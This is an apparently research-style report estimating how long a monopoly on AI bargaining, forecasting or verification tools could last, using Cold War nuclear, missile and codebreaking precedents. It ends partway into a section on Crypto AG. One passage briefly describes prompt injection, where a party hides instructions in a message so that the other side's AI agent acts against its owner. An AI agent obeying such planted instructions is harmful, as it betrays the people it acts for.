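# How long a monopoly on strategic AI capabilities could last

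## What would a monopoly on AI bargaining, forecasting or verification tools be, and when would it end?

AI tools for bargaining, forecasting and verification help a government or company to negotiate, to estimate the probability of future events, or to check whether the other party to an agreement is keeping it. Early versions of all three exist, and many of the newer ones run on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A state or company that got a strong version first would have a monopoly on it for a while. How much the monopoly mattered would depend a good deal on how long it lasted, since a few weeks might cover one round of talks and ten years might cover the whole life of an arms treaty.

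The research organisation Forethought has argued for deliberately building such tools early. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists forecasting systems, automated negotiation and automated treaty verification among the applications that could help humanity through a period of dangerous technology. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) also groups these kinds of tool together. Forethought expects the market to supply most valuable applications soon after they become feasible, so a determined developer might bring commercially attractive ones forward by only weeks or months, and less profitable ones by many months or even years. These figures are guesses about how much sooner a tool could arrive, but the developer would probably be the only one to have it for part of that time.

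### The three kinds of tool

The fullest public trial of a bargaining system was an office market that the AI company Anthropic ran among 69 of its employees in December 2025 and described in *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic's model, Claude, interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy. An AI agent with $100 to spend then acted for each of them, posting offers, haggling in ordinary language and closing deals without human approval. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

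Officials have described using AI more to prepare for negotiations than to bargain. TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks* reports that Kirill Dmitriev, a special envoy of the Russian president, said a negotiator can show an AI system a draft agreement and ask how it could better reflect Russia's position. Vaswani's *AI can't broker peace* reports that Singapore's foreign minister used open-source software to build himself a searchable store of transcripts and speeches. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a more ambitious design, in which each party has an AI delegate that learns the party's wishes and works out a strategy. A neutral mediator hears private information from each side, keeps it from the other, and searches for deals that both would accept. Forethought thinks nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes talks would need.

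An AI forecaster is usually a general model inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and leads it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test of one from the startup FutureSearch, which was asked how likely it is that the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had sent out three sub-agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7% and gave its reasons. Such systems are now good. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup only covers events up to about four months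 ahead. Governments have begun to buy AI forecasting services. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting firm Mantic has worked for the British government.

An AI tool for verification is already in use. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards body, check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use. Between visits they rely on cameras, which produce thousands of hours of footage. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, worked with the inspectors to train a model that picks out moments when something relevant may have happened. The centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the model cut the number of events for close human review in a six-month period from 700 to 11, though this is the developer's own figure.

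Other verification tools would use other kinds of data. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, propose keeping the limits of New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic arsenals, without sending inspectors to bases. Each side would open its silo doors as satellites passed over, and AI would help find, classify and count bombers in the images. Verifying agreements about AI itself would require computing data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers re-running part of a data centre's declared work to confirm that its chips did what the owner claimed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps the network traffic of a group of AI chips and processes it for later checking.

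One side could monopolise only some of these tools. A neutral mediator, or an auditor that both parties hire, works only if both accept it. But one side could have sole access to a delegate that argues on its behalf, a forecaster it consults in private, or software that analyses satellite images without anyone's permission.

### Three terms for the models underneath

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Models lose this status quickly. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 in the office market of December 2025 and, in its April 2026 account, called it "our then-frontier model".

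An *open-weight model* is a model that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer cannot recall them. Most frontier developers instead keep the parameters on their own machines and sell access to the model.

*Distillation* means training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. The developer needs access to the stronger model's outputs but not to its parameters. Distillation is one way followers catch up.

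### Monopoly and lead, lag and gap

A *monopoly* is the period in which only one actor can use a capability. A *lead* is looser, because rivals can have a weaker version of the same capability. Project Deal is a clear example of a lead. In two parallel runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either Opus 4.5 or a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. Everyone had an agent, so nobody had a monopoly, but for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12.

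Those dollar figures reflect a *capability gap*, which is how much better the leader's system is than the follower's at one moment. A *lag* is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. This lag is a blogger's estimate, though an informed one.

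The two quantities are easy to confuse, and they can move differently. Write C(t) for the leader's capability at time t and L for the lag. The follower now stands where the leader stood L ago, so the gap is

G(t) = C(t) − C(t − L).

If the leader improves at a steady rate r, the capability gap is r × L, where L is the follower's lag. Suppose the lag is half a year and we measure ability on an invented scale. If both developers improve by 10 points a year, the gap is 5 points. If both speed up to 30 points a year, the gap grows to 15, even though the follower is still half a year behind. Forethought makes the same point, warning that small differences in time could mean major differences in capability while AI advances quickly. A large enough gap could amount to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets its holder dominate all others, but we can't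 tell from the size of a gap alone how long it will last.

Any claim that a state has a monopoly, or that the monopoly has ended, also needs to name the task. In forecasting, for example, a negotiator cares less about whether a government will fall than about whether it would sign if offered a certain concession. The second question is conditional, and AI finds such questions harder. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that the systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts it consulted still rate AI below the top human forecasters on them. A rival could therefore match a state's forecaster on ordinary questions and remain well behind on the ones that matter in talks.

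### Starting and stopping the clock

The measured length of a monopoly depends on whether it is counted from the first working version, the first real use, or the day outsiders learn that the capability exists. These dates can be far apart. Project Deal ran in December 2025 and Anthropic published it on 24 April 2026, so counting from disclosure would miss more than four months, even though the project was never especially secret. Foreign ministries may take longer than firms to put a working version to use, since Forethought expects diplomacy to adopt coordination tools more slowly than business does.

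Disclosure also matters because a rival who does not know that a capability exists has less reason to hurry. In Anthropic's market, people with the weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is even-handed, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by the weaker Haiku agents 4.06. This was a small pilot, and a foreign ministry would examine its results more closely than the volunteers did. Still, the pilot suggests that people who are out-bargained may not realize that the other side has a better tool.

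When a monopoly ends depends on which follower matters. The *nearest rival* is whoever gets the capability second, perhaps a competing company. A *rival state* is the government on the other side of a negotiation. *Everyone* means that anyone can buy or download the capability. Strictly, the monopoly ends when the nearest rival catches up, because two actors then have the tool. But a government negotiating with an adversary may not care that a friendly company has caught up, and for its purposes the monopoly continues. The lag before a follower catches up therefore has to be given separately for each kind of follower.

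A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. A government laboratory gets a bargaining system working in January 2030. Diplomats first use it in January 2031, and a newspaper reveals it in January 2032. Meanwhile, a company in an allied country builds an equally good system in July 2031. A rival state gets one in January 2033, and somebody publishes an open-weight version in January 2035.

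| Clock starts at | Until the nearest rival | Until the rival state | Until everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working version | 18 months | 3 years | 5 years |
| First use | 6 months | 2 years | 4 years |
| Disclosure | already over | 1 year | 3 years |

Three historians could agree on every event and still disagree about whether the monopoly lasted five years, lasted six months or ended before the public heard of it, because they define a monopoly and its end differently.

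### Matched, countered or opened

A monopoly is *matched* when a rival builds the same thing. In forecasting this can be cheap. Jeffrey Liang, working alone, won September's Metaculus Cup with a system on which he estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. According to the Hindustan Times, he beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. One tournament may overstate his system's ability, and bargaining or verification tools may be harder to build, but his result shows that a latecomer can compete with rivals that have an early start and a large budget.

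A monopoly is *countered* when a rival makes the capability useless, whether or not the rival has it too. Changing a cipher, for example, does this to a codebreaker. The obvious way to counter a verification tool is to give it false evidence. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lists manipulated satellite imagery among the risks for International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who already use machine learning on such images. For bargaining agents, Anthropic points to prompt injection, in which one party hides instructions in a message so that the other party's agent does something its owner never wanted. Countering can end the leader's advantage even if the follower never reaches the leader's level, so how long the monopoly lasts no longer depends on the follower's lag.

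A monopoly is *opened* when someone sells or publishes the capability. In 2021, researchers outside government found 320 new missile silos in China (Korda 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). Once, only states with spy satellites could find such things from orbit. FutureSearch sells forecasts that take ten minutes and cost a few dollars, while a team of top human forecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week. Selling opens a monopoly less completely than publishing does, since a seller can turn customers away or cut them off later. Under a *restricted release*, a developer makes a model available only to selected users, so the monopoly ends only for them.

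The ways a monopoly can end also differ in which followers they affect. Publication can end it for all followers on the same day. Rivals usually match the capability one at a time, and a countermeasure may help only the party that devised it.

### Why the estimate needs both history and AI data

Past monopolies on strategic technology are useful evidence because they have ended, so historians can measure how long they lasted. They can date the first atomic bomb and the second country's first test, or the years in which one side read another's messages. But those technologies differed from AI tools. A bomb needs fissile material and a spy satellite needs a rocket, whereas a follower can sometimes copy software in an afternoon. The record is also biased towards monopolies that somebody eventually disclosed.

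Data on AI developers are much more relevant to these tools, because the tools run on the models whose progress the data track. But the data cover only a few years, and many of the most important leads have not ended. An AI first won the Metaculus Cup about a month ago, which is too recent to tell how long the best forecasting systems will stay ahead of the rest. Public data also omit anything governments keep secret. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the forecasting startup Preseen, told Hürriyet Daily News that he was "a little bit scared" because Russia or China might have better systems.

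## How long did nuclear and missile leads last in the Cold War?

The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons for four years and six weeks, from its first atomic test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The two countries then raced for hydrogen bombs, intercontinental missiles, satellites, missile submarines and missiles with several warheads. In each of these races, the leader's nearest competitor was also its geopolitical rival, so a single lag measures the lead over both.

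The choice of milestone makes more difference. The table gives two milestones where a reasonable person could pick either.

| Milestone | Leader | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, counting the Soviet single-stage device | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
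| Hydrogen bomb, two-stage designs only | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 37 months |
| Intercontinental missile, first full-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months (Soviet lead) |
| Intercontinental missile, first in service | United States, September 1959 | Soviet Union, January 1960 | 4 months |
| Satellite, first in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months (Soviet lead) |
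| Ballistic missile, first launch from a submarine | Soviet Union, September 1955 | United States, July 1960 | 58 months (Soviet lead) |
| Submarine with sixteen missiles, first in service | United States, December 1959 | Soviet Union, November 1967 | nearly 8 years |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads, first in service | United States, June 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years |

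The American lead in hydrogen bombs lasted about nine months or three years, depending on which of two Soviet designs is counted. In the American test of 1952, a fission bomb set off a separate stage of fusion fuel, a design that can be scaled up almost without limit. It yielded about 10 megatons. The Soviet device of August 1953 had layers of fusion fuel wrapped around a single fission core and yielded about 0.4 megatons. *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, published by the Wilson Center, quotes CIA historians who count this device as a thermonuclear weapon and stress that it came only nine months after the American test. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb until November 1955, which is the better date for when it reached the American level. Even the later date slightly overstates the American lead, because the 1952 device was far too heavy for any aircraft to carry,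 and the Soviet Union dropped a two-stage bomb from a plane six months before the United States did.

Which country led in intercontinental missiles depends on the milestone. The Soviet R-7 flew its full range fifteen months before the American Atlas did, and the same rocket launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans concluded that a "missile gap" favored the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union was slow to build a missile force. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) cites a 1961 American intelligence estimate of four Soviet intercontinental missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones.

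For submarines, the lag depends even more on which milestone is used. The Soviet Union was nearly five years ahead in launching a missile from a submarine, but nearly eight years behind in fielding a submarine force that could threaten the other side's cities from a safe distance. The Soviet submarine of 1955 had to surface to fire, and its missile flew only about 150 kilometres. The USS *George Washington* could fire sixteen missiles while submerged, each with a range of about 2,200 kilometres.

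### Bostrom's table of technology races

Nick Bostrom collected similar dates in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asks how far ahead of its rivals an AI project might get. These are his years for six of the ten countries in his table.

| Technology | US | USSR | UK | France | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 | 1974 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 | 1998 |
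| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 1971 | 1965 | 1970 | 1980 |
| Human launch | 1961 | 1961 | none | none | 2003 | none |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 | 2012 |
| Multiple warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 1979 | 1985 | 2007 | 2014 |

Bostrom estimates the gaps between the superpowers, in the order of the table's rows, at roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical.

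Most of the superpower dates in Bostrom's table hold up, but three entries need a comment. The table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, but its 36-month gap fits only the two-stage test of 1955. The four-month gap for the intercontinental missile is measured from entry into service, so it leaves out the earlier Soviet lead in flight tests. The one-month gap for human launch is between Yuri Gagarin's orbit in April 1961 and Alan Shepard's fifteen-minute suborbital flight in May. The first American to orbit was John Glenn in February 1962, ten months after Gagarin. Some entries for smaller countries are even less reliable. For instance, the table dates North Korea's intercontinental missile to 2006, when the rocket failed less than a minute into its flight.

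Three of the six lags were four months or less and the other three were three years or more, so an average would describe none of them well. Both superpowers also badly wanted the technologies on this list. Including stealth aircraft, which rivals took decades to match, would add a longer lag.

The table also shows how much the lag depends on the follower. Britain tested an atomic bomb seven years after the United States, France fifteen years after and China nineteen. Not every country has the bomb even now, 81 years after the first US test.

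### What forecasters expected

American officials had to guess how long the atomic monopoly would last, because their plans for diplomacy and demobilisation depended on it. In September 1945 Henry Stimson wrote that it might last anywhere from four to twenty years, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*.

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin traces the estimates that Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, gave in autumn 1945 of how long other countries would need to build an atomic bomb. In September, Groves expected the Soviet Union to need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October, he told the House of Representatives that another country would need five to twenty years. In November, he told the Senate that the Soviets would need fifteen to twenty years if they worked in complete secrecy, and probably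 closer to twenty.

Many scientists expected a shorter monopoly. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, advised Stimson in September 1944 that the Soviets could build a bomb in three or four years, according to the official history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. The physicist Leo Szilard gave Congress an estimate of six years. His colleagues Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five, based on each country's incentives, scientists, industry and access to uranium. According to Time's *Science*, Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, thought it might take three.

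According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005), the CIA first estimated in October 1946 that the Soviets would build an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947, its analysts doubted that the Soviets could build one before 1953. By July 1948, they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated that forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

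| Forecast | Implied date | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | 1947–48 | 1 to 2 years too early |
| Szilard, October 1945 | 1951 | about 2 years too late |
| Groves, November 1945 | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Bethe and Seitz, 1946 | 1951 | about 2 years too late |
| Langmuir, 1946 | 1949 | correct |
| CIA, October 1946 | 1950–53 | up to 4 years too late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee, July 1948 | January 1951 | 17 months too late |
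| CIA, July 1948 | mid-1953 | nearly 4 years too late |

People with more secret information tended to make worse predictions of when the Soviets would get the bomb. This doesn't mean that ignorance helped, since with so many forecasts in circulation, a few were likely to come close. The US Air Force also got the date about right, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010). But Gordin points out that the Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, had an interest in predicting a near threat, just as the Navy had an interest in predicting a distant one.

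Gordin's main complaint is that forecasters rarely specified what they were forecasting. "Five years" might have meant five years until the Soviets understood the design, had a working reactor, tested a bomb or built up a stockpile. People who said five years in 1945 were also still saying it in 1947 and 1949, without subtracting the time that had passed.

### Uranium, industry and spies

The CIA's worst error was to trust pre-war geological surveys and conclude that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviets back for years. A country needs large amounts of uranium whether it makes a uranium bomb or breeds plutonium in reactors. Groves had quietly bought up most of the world's supply, and by Gordin's account an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the uranium then known, most of it from the Belgian Congo. The ore available to the United States could be more than half uranium, while Soviet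 ore often contained only 1 or 2%.

They had good evidence to the contrary. From December 1946 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. So much calcium had no plausible non-nuclear use. Steury reports that it implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts relied on a less reliable estimate of Soviet ore supplies and decided that a programme of that size was impossible. The CIA's July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* did raise its figure for Soviet uranium, and therefore the number of bombs the Soviets might build, but it left the date of the first one at mid-1953.

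The shortage was real, though, and Gordin thinks it slowed the Soviet project significantly. The analysts underestimated how much effort Stalin would put into getting around it. A later estimate, the CIA's *NIE 11-3A-54* (1954), found that most of the uranium from Eastern Europe came from ore with an average content of perhaps 0.03 to 0.3%. Only a vast amount of hand sorting could explain the output.

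Groves made a similar mistake about industry. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, reports that Groves consulted the companies that had built his factories. An official at the chemical company DuPont told him that the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things", even with the plans. The vice president of Union Carbide said they would need at least ten years to build a plant like the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated bomb-grade uranium by forcing gas through millions of fine barriers. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, estimated at least four or five years for a plutonium plant like the one at Hanford, Washington, if the Soviets had the basic plans.

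Carpenter's estimate was about right, and it mattered most because the first Soviet bomb used plutonium. The Soviets could therefore test it without first mastering the process that Union Carbide thought would take ten years. Groves had assumed that they would have to repeat the whole American effort. In June 1948, fourteen months before the Soviet test, he was still claiming in a magazine that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb within a decade, even if the United States had sent it complete blueprints at the end of the war.

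By then Soviet agents had sent a good deal of that information. None of these forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage, and CIA analysts maintained until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from it. Groves seems to have left it out of his forecast even though he knew more than most about Soviet spying on his project.

The American nuclear monopoly could easily have ended without Washington noticing. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that even an interim American system for detecting foreign tests was running routinely only by the spring of 1949. The system picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test within days, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. The Soviets had kept quiet about it, so if they had tested a year earlier, American leaders might have gone on believing they still had a monopoly.

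### How many bombs the United States had

The United States had few bombs while it had a monopoly on them. The Department of Energy (1993) published figures for the early American stockpile that are lower than the unofficial ones in NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*. The Soviet figures in the last column are from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

| Year | US, official | US, unofficial | Soviet Union |
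|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 640 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 1,005 | 50 |

Even fewer bombs were ready than these numbers suggest. In April 1947 the United States probably had parts for seven bombs, but none was fully assembled.

American war plans give a rough idea of how many bombs the military thought it needed. The plan that the Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted around the end of 1948 called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. By either American count, the stockpile was smaller than that in 1948 and larger in 1949, so the United States had enough bombs to carry out the plan for at most about the last year of its four-year monopoly.

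The American lead outlasted the monopoly. On the unofficial count, the United States had 110 warheads in 1948 and the Soviet Union reached 120 in 1953, so the Soviet Union was about five years behind in numbers. The gap grew from 234 warheads in 1949 to 1,316 in 1953, because the United States was building much faster.

### Could the United States have used its four years?

Some people think the monopoly was enough, or nearly enough, for the United States to dominate the world, and that American leaders chose not to use it that way. Bostrom writes that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one. In a debate about this in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on his book, JoshuaFox suggested that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and rebuilt its stockpile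 while the Soviet Union was still recovering. The production figures lend this some support. The United States built only 4 bombs in 1947 but 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. The small stockpile was therefore partly a result of peacetime priorities, and a government set on conquest would presumably have built more bombs sooner.

Another reader, Lumifer, replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from worse in 1941 and 1942, when it lost a huge amount of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing. The loss of a few more cities might have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. It is also unclear how many bombers would have got through, since the American planes were slow and the Soviets had fighters and anti-aircraft guns. In May 1949, a committee of senior American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed the plan to attack 70 cities. It estimated that the attack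 would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, and that this would not by itself make the Soviets surrender.

The sceptics seem to have the stronger case for the years up to 1948. A first strike with nine or thirteen bombs would have begun a long war in Europe against a very large army. The arguments are more evenly balanced for the last year, when the stockpile was growing fast, though even then the Harmon committee did not expect the bombs to be enough.

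It is hard to find a diplomatic concession that the United States won through its nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all atomic resources under an international authority, but the Soviets objected to the verification terms and the talks deadlocked. Two years later Stalin blockaded West Berlin, although the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. He might have pushed harder without the American monopoly.

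Secrecy may have made the American stockpile more useful than its size suggests, because a rival who cannot count the leader's weapons may overestimate them. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. McMahon had written the law that governed the American atomic programme, and he complained that hardly anyone knew the answer. The secrecy also made it harder for Congress to notice how few bombs there were.

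### What shortened the lag

A study by the research organisation Rand, reported in Time, found that by 1940 Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced as any country's. But the Soviet bomb project had low priority, because the war took nearly all the country's resources and nobody could be sure that a bomb would work. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that it would, and two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin ordered an all-out programme.

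This explains most of the 49 months. When a follower starts in earnest only after the leader has succeeded, the lag is roughly the time the follower takes to build the weapon. The Soviets took four years from Stalin's order. The Americans, by Gordin's reckoning, had taken three and a half, and no country has matched that speed since. So the Soviets were not especially fast, even with a proven idea and stolen plans. The lag was limited to about four years because they began soon after the Americans succeeded. The superpowers' intercontinental missiles entered service only four months apart partly because both governments had made them a priority in 1954, without waiting for the other to succeed.

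Proof that a bomb was possible also saved Soviet engineers effort, because they no longer had to worry that a line of work might lead nowhere. Steury calls this advantage "incalculable". In August 1945 the American government published a technical history of its bomb project, the Smyth report, which described the main routes to a bomb.

Spies supplied much of what the report left out. The best known, Klaus Fuchs, was a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. Historians had long known of three Soviet spies at Los Alamos, and in 2019 Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth, an engineer named Oscar Seborer (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019). Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, insisted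 that the first Soviet bomb copy the American one, although his own scientists had a lighter and better design.

Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years. The Federation of American Scientists says two, citing others' estimates. The Soviets tested their own improved design in September 1951, two years after they tested their copy of the American bomb, which fits that figure. This is weak evidence, because the scientists had the first bomb to learn from and less reason to hurry. Stolen drawings also could not supply uranium or make a reactor work. The history site Weapons and Warfare reports that trouble with the plutonium reactor alone delayed the first test by eighteen months. If the usual estimate is right, the monopoly would have lasted five or six years without the spies, and the British forecast of January 1951 for the first Soviet bomb would have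 been about right.

The effect of the crash programme is harder to quantify, but it probably mattered more. Gordin argues that ordinary assessments of the Soviet economy did not account for Stalin's ability to strip factories from occupied Europe, send prospectors across Central Asia and take resources from a hungry population without facing unrest. Britain got the bomb later, even though its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project and it had legitimately learned much of what the Soviets had to steal. Its government did not decide to build a bomb until January 1947, gave the work far fewer resources than the Soviet Union did, and tested its first one in October 1952, three years after the Soviets.

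## How long did advantages in codebreaking last?

A state that can read another's messages keeps its advantage for as long as the other state goes on using the broken cipher. In four well-documented cases, the advantage lasted between two and nearly fifty years. It lasted only while the victim didn't know, or didn't believe, that its messages were being read, whereas the whole world knew about the American bomb from August 1945. No rival ended any of these advantages by developing the same ability, because a second codebreaker does not stop the first from reading the messages.

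| Messages | Readers | Start | End | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese diplomatic telegrams | United States | February 1920 | October 1929 | 9 years 8 months | The United States closed its own bureau, and Japan changed its ciphers in 1931 |
| German Enigma messages | Poland, then Britain and its allies | December 1932 | May 1945 | 12 years, with gaps | Germany's defeat |
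| Soviet military messages | United States and Britain | 1945–46 | August–October 1948 | 2 to 3 years | Countered with new ciphers and cables |
| Messages of Crypto AG's customers | United States and West Germany | June 1970 | 2018 | 48 years | The CIA sold the company, and journalists exposed it in 2020 |

### The Japanese telegrams of 1921

The closest precedent for a bargaining aid that only one side has comes from the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. A small secret American bureau in New York, later known as the Black Chamber, read Japan's instructions to its delegates. Its head, the former State Department code clerk Herbert Yardley, had promised in July 1919 to solve Japan's diplomatic code within a year or resign, although neither he nor anyone on his staff knew Japanese. According to *The Many Lives of Herbert O.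 Yardley*, an official American biography, he solved it within five months, and the bureau translated its first message in February 1920.

At the conference, Japan wanted seven tons of large warships for every ten that the United States or Britain had. On 28 November 1921, the Japanese government told its chief delegate that he could accept six if pressed. Yardley's staff had translated the telegram by 2 December. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, kept pressing, and about a week later Japan accepted six.

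The telegrams may have mattered less than Yardley thought. *The Black Chamber* (2021), by historians at the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, calls the bureau's output during the conference "of mixed importance", because some translations came late and covered what newspapers had already printed. Messages deciphered the previous summer had also suggested that Japan would compromise, and Hughes hardly changed his plan during the talks. Still, the NSA history credits the decrypts with helping American negotiators hold out for the minimum Japan would accept, and calls the conference the only time the bureau's work clearly affected policy or a negotiation.

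The United States, not Japan, ended this advantage. The bureau shrank to six people in 1924, and telegraph companies grew reluctant to hand over copies of messages. In 1929 the State Department withdrew its funding, either to save money or because the new Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, thought the work dishonourable. When the naval powers met again in London in 1930, Stimson led the American delegation without a bureau to read Japan's telegrams, though British codebreakers were reading them.

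Yardley lost his job just as the Depression began, and in 1931 he published a bestselling book about the bureau. Japan's foreign ministry asked to buy 138 copies to warn its embassies and soon began to replace its hand ciphers with a machine. In October the US Navy reported that a foreign navy, almost certainly Japan's, had completely changed its systems. The US Navy expected that reconstructing them would take all its own codebreakers at least two years. The US Army did not start on the new diplomatic machine until 1936, but then solved it fairly quickly. The Naval History and Heritage Command recounts that the US Navy got the keys to some of Japan's remaining hand ciphers by "borrowing" them from a Japanese consulate, sometimes before they came into use.

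The American advantage lasted eleven and a half years if we count until Japan began to change its ciphers, but the Americans didn't use it in the last two. Japan may also have learned earlier that the Americans had broken its ciphers. NSA's *Herbert O. Yardley Collection* includes documents from a 1968 inquiry into claims that Yardley had worked for the Japanese. If he did, Japan was slow to act on what he told it.

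### Enigma and the Soviet ciphers

Enigma was a German cipher machine whose turning wheels changed the substitution for every letter. The sender and receiver had to start their machines from the same secret setting. Codebreakers found the setting by guessing part of a message and using machines to rule out settings inconsistent with the guess.

Polish mathematicians broke Enigma in December 1932 and kept the secret for six and a half years, until they shared it with Britain and France in July 1939. Germany set the codebreakers back several times without knowing that Enigma had been broken. In December 1938 it introduced two extra wheels, which shut the Poles out of most messages. In 1942 it added a fourth wheel to the Atlantic submarines' machines, which stopped the British from reading their messages for more than ten months. The German submarine command suspected a leak more than once,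 but its experts assured it that the cipher was safe.

Britain kept its breaking of Enigma secret for 29 years after the war, although thousands of people knew about it. Apart from accounts in Polish and French that few outsiders noticed, the story first became public in 1974 in *The Ultra Secret*, by the former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham. The secrecy still had some value after Germany's defeat because other governments kept using similar machines. But counting those years as part of the Enigma advantage would add decades when there were no wartime German messages left to intercept.

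The advantage over the Soviet Union lasted much less time. Peterson's *Before BOURBON* dates the joint American and British project against Soviet messages to August 1945. By October 1946, the codebreakers had broken into several military systems. In late August 1948, they intercepted an order from the Soviet general staff to send encrypted messages only by cable, which radio operators could not pick up. The radio links went silent one after another, and when they came back they used new ciphers and procedures. American codebreakers call this "Black Friday", and Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes* dates it to 29 October, but Gonzalez (2020) describes changes over several months, which fits the August order better.

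The Soviets were probably acting on a tip. NSA's *The Days of BOURBON* blames William Weisband, a Soviet spy who worked as a linguist in the US Army's codebreaking service. But the Soviets may also have learned of their weaknesses by questioning captured German codebreakers, or may have been improving their security anyway.

The Soviets could not counter the decryption of messages they had already sent. From the 1940s until 1980, American codebreakers worked on Soviet intelligence telegrams in a project later called Venona. Each translation took about one person-year. Kim Philby, a Soviet spy in British intelligence, was assigned to the project as a liaison officer, so the Soviets knew of it by 1951 at the latest. Yet it stayed top secret until 1995 (Hatch 2022), so the American public learned of it more than forty years after the Soviet government did.

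### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and had it weaken the machines it sold to some customers so they could read their messages.

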